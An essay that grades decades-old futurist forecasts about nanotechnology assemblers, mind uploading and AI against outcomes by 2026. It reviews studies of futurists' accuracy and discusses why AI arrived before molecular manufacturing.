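In 1995, the magazine *Extropy* printed "Future Forecasts", in which seven contributors estimated when people would have unlimited lifespans and when self-copying machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index to the magazine, lists the contributors as Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. Maxwell Tabarrok looked back at their answers in a piece he announced in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023).

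Drexler's answers were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 people would have assemblers, uploaded minds, a way to revive frozen patients, and a substantial part of the economy beyond Earth. His defenders can say that he was wrong only by a factor of two if all this exists by about 2057. He had done well with computing, predicting in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within about a decade. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

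Linksvayer (1998) replied to a message mentioning that the company Zyvex had promised an assembler in five to ten years. Linksvayer joked that nanotechnology might progress like a software project, with 90 percent of the work done in ten years and "the other 90%" taking another ninety.

| Forecaster and year | Technology | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Map of all the connections in a human brain | 1999 to 2009, given $1 billion | Missed |
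| *Wired* article, 1993 | Computer parts the size of molecules | About 2015 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Drexler, 1995 | Assemblers | 2015 | Missed |
| Drexler, 1995 | Uploaded minds | By 2026 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Computer as powerful as a brain for $1,000 | 2020s | Met, by his estimate of the brain |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By 2033 | Open |
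| Zyvex, 1998 | Assembler | 2003 to 2008 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | AI | 2020 | Too early |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Uploading | 2040 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Smarter-than-human AI built by his own team | 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Remaining life expectancy growing by over a year each year | By 2011 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Missed |
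| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Treder, 2005 | Molecular manufacturing | By 2015 | Missed |
| Lenat, 2005 | Singularity | By 2015 | Missed |
| Hall, 2008 | AI | 2010s | Too early |
| Hall, 2008 | Nanotechnology | 2020s | Open |
| Hall, February 2009 | Nanotechnology | 2030 or 2040 | Open |
| Hall, 2011 | AIs replacing scientists and other professionals | By 2021 | Missed |

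In the table, every assembler forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Kurzweil's is off by only about a year so far, but Drexler's and Treder's are off by eleven years and Yudkowsky's by sixteen. Nothing suggests that an assembler is about to appear, so these errors will probably grow.

The forecasts for AI were also too early, but by less. In 2020, Yudkowsky's date for AI, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write fluently but not reliably do a professional's work. Agents began to do that about five years later. If Hassabis is right that AI will meet the stricter definition in 2028 or 2029, Yudkowsky was eight or nine years early for AI, compared with at least eighteen for nanotechnology.

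Yudkowsky gave his dates on the condition that none of the technologies would help the others. Such a condition normally makes a forecast hard to grade, but this one held for AI, because assemblers never arrived to build faster computers for it. His date for AI can therefore be tested much like an ordinary prediction.

Traders on one prediction exchange were more cautious at the time. Linksvayer found two nanotechnology claims there with a deadline of 2000. Their last prices were 12 and 5 out of 100, so the traders thought them unlikely.

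### Who got the order right

Hall expected AI in the 2010s, which was too early, but he consistently placed nanotechnology after it, and that order was right. Moravec and Bostrom both expected AI to arrive on ordinary computers without needing assemblers, and it did. Drexler did not clearly say whether AGI or assemblers would come first, but he expected automated engineering to surpass human engineers before molecular technology matured, which still looks likely.

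In 2000, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI, and in 2005 Kurzweil predicted a gap of about four years. Both were wrong about the order if current AI counts as having arrived. On the strictest definition, neither technology has arrived and the order is still undecided, but an assembler would have to appear very soon to come first. Treder gave a date but did not choose an order, so only his date can be wrong.

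Yudkowsky did better than his opponents on uploading. In June 1999 he called uploading "an order of magnitude more difficult than writing a mind from scratch," and AI is now far ahead of it. Den Otter and Clark expected nanotechnology to make uploading straightforward, but nobody has tested that claim because the nanotechnology has not arrived.

There are too few forecasts to show much skill at predicting which technology would come first. A guess between two technologies has an even chance of being right, and several of the forecasters shared sources and ideas. Their reasons are more informative. Moravec was right that ordinary chips would be enough, and Hall was right that AI would attract far more money than assemblers.

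The technologies also did not arrive together, though many futurists had expected them to. An October 1998 message to the Extropians list projected that several trends would meet in about 2025, when there would be "a lot of converging, synergetic Singularity tech." Of the four technologies, only AI came close to that date.

### How well futurists do in general

Three larger studies help show whether these mistakes are typical, but all three grade what people predicted and when, not the order in which they expected technologies to arrive.

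In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded forecasts old enough to check, to find out which methods of prediction work. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people whose records were already familiar. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, the highest score. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly been too vague to grade. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything and seldom examined their mistakes.

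Because everyone on the list did badly, Luu added people remembered for good predictions, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100 percent. Luu admits that adding them may have biased the comparison. The percentages also don't account for how difficult the predictions were. Caplan mostly bet against other people's unlikely predictions, a reliable method that would never have produced a forecast of AGI.

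Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the grader. He has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 percent, were correct or essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he points to trends such as the resolution of brain scans, which he says doubles every year. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited for the 86 percent figure, and put the accuracy at 7 percent.

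Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, used a different set, the 172 predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers rated 30 percent as true and 57 percent as false. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was better than chance because the predictions were quite specific, but he had no way to calculate the rate expected by chance.

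Readers found other problems with the method. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be "intelligent" and that local roads would still mostly be conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, although the second needed no foresight. Many of the predictions depend on each other, so one mistake about the speed of computers can make several wrong. People who volunteer to grade Kurzweil may not be typical judges.

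Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers judged more than half of his twenty-year predictions strongly wrong. One reader of the earlier assessment thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software, such as speech recognition and live translation, much better. This pattern fits his forecasts for AI and nanotechnology, as well as a set of 100 forecasts from 1967 described by Open Philanthropy. The panel grading the 1967 set gave some of its best ratings to forecasts about computing and communications, and some of its worst to human hibernation.

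*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) takes a more favourable view of futurists, but readers disputed its grading. In 1949 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that people would have space travel in much less than fifty years. The graders marked this prediction wrong, although the first person reached space twelve years later.

Armstrong and Sotala studied forecasts of AI in particular. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of these 95 predictions, and non-experts made 33. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

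Armstrong and Sotala found that about 34 percent of the experts' predictions and 39 percent of the non-experts' put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar. Finney had already complained in 1997 that the Singularity always seemed to be 20 or 30 years away. The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

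Their method reduces Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to the single year 2017, which would count as a failure today although his forecast is still open. Some of the 95 predictions were about AI below the human level and others about superintelligence, and Armstrong did not adjust the dates to make them comparable. Fifteen failures are also too few to establish a pattern. Finally, a date in the suspicious range can still be right. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away when he published it in 2005, and it may turn out to be close.

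### Why AI came first

Money is the most obvious explanation for why AI came first, but it does not seem to be enough. Leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars every few months, far more than anyone has spent on assemblers. But drug companies were spending over $100 billion a year on research well before AI companies were, and they did not produce enhanced scientists. AI's most important early success also needed little money. The program described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) beat earlier image-recognition programs by a wide margin using two graphics cards made for video games. Large investments came later, once companies could see that the method worked, which is roughly the sequence Hall had expected for AI.

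Experiments in AI are also fast and cheap. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network in about six days. When a program fails, researchers can change it and try again, and when it works, they can copy it at almost no cost. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and anyone trying to raise a more intelligent generation has to wait twenty years. In nanotechnology, researchers first have to build the tool they want to experiment with. Fast, cheap experiments explain why AI could advance quickly once it had a good method, but researchers could also run programs quickly in the 1980s, when they made little progress.

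Data helps to explain the difference. By the 2010s, people had put enormous amounts of writing and pictures on the Internet for other reasons, and AI developers could train on them, whereas Lenat's team had spent two decades typing knowledge into Cyc by hand. Proteins are a useful test because biologists had spent fifty years collecting the structures of natural proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 of these structures, and predicting protein shapes became one of the areas of biology where AI advanced fastest. Nobody has a comparable collection of successful reactions by molecular machines.

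Computers also improved enough without assemblers. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale for $699 in 2020, can do about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ low-precision calculations a second. That slightly exceeds Moravec's estimate for the brain, although these calculations are simpler than the instructions he counted. In a 1996 magazine panel described in *MEDIA* (Sullivan, 1996), the software developer Marc Andreessen expected Moore's law to stay relevant until 2020, which was about right.

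Others thought computing would need to shrink much further. A 1993 *Wired* forecast in Elon University's database predicted that by about 2015 "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket." Today's AI runs in buildings full of chips. AI companies could buy more computers when they could not make them small enough, but someone trying to build the first assembler has no existing machine to buy more of.

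These explanations work best together, because chips made large experiments possible, data gave the programs something to learn from, and early results attracted money for more chips and data. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) argues that a singularity requires capabilities to grow faster than difficulties. Over the past fifteen years, AI has met that condition better than the other technologies because its developers could deal with many difficulties by using more computing power.

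### Whether AI is speeding up the other technologies

Drexler, Yudkowsky and Hall all expected AI to speed up work on molecules. AI has done this most clearly in protein design, where Drexler's route to nanotechnology begins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Hassabis and John Jumper for using AlphaFold to predict the shapes of natural ones.

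These designs work outside the computer. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used AI to design small proteins that stick to some of the most dangerous toxins in cobra venom. They needed to test relatively few designs, and the best ones saved mice from a lethal dose. Manufacturers usually make antivenom by injecting venom into horses or other animals and collecting the antibodies. The new proteins must still go through human trials before anyone can sell them as a medicine, and AI has not made the human body respond to treatment any faster. If design takes weeks instead of years but trials still take most of a decade, the total time falls only modestly.

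AI has so far helped only with the start of Drexler's route to nanotechnology. A protein that sticks to a toxin is a useful part, but an assembler would need many parts that move together under a program's control. Yudkowsky's claim that a superhuman intelligence could get from proteins to molecular tools in about a week has therefore yet to be confirmed. But better software has removed an obstacle that held up chemists for decades.

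The help has gone almost entirely in one direction, since AI needed neither assemblers nor nanobots.

AI has also made brain maps practical. The team that mapped the fruit fly brain used AI to trace neurons through millions of microscope images, much as Merkle had proposed in 1989. People then spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years, so mapping one depends on software that hardly ever needs correcting.
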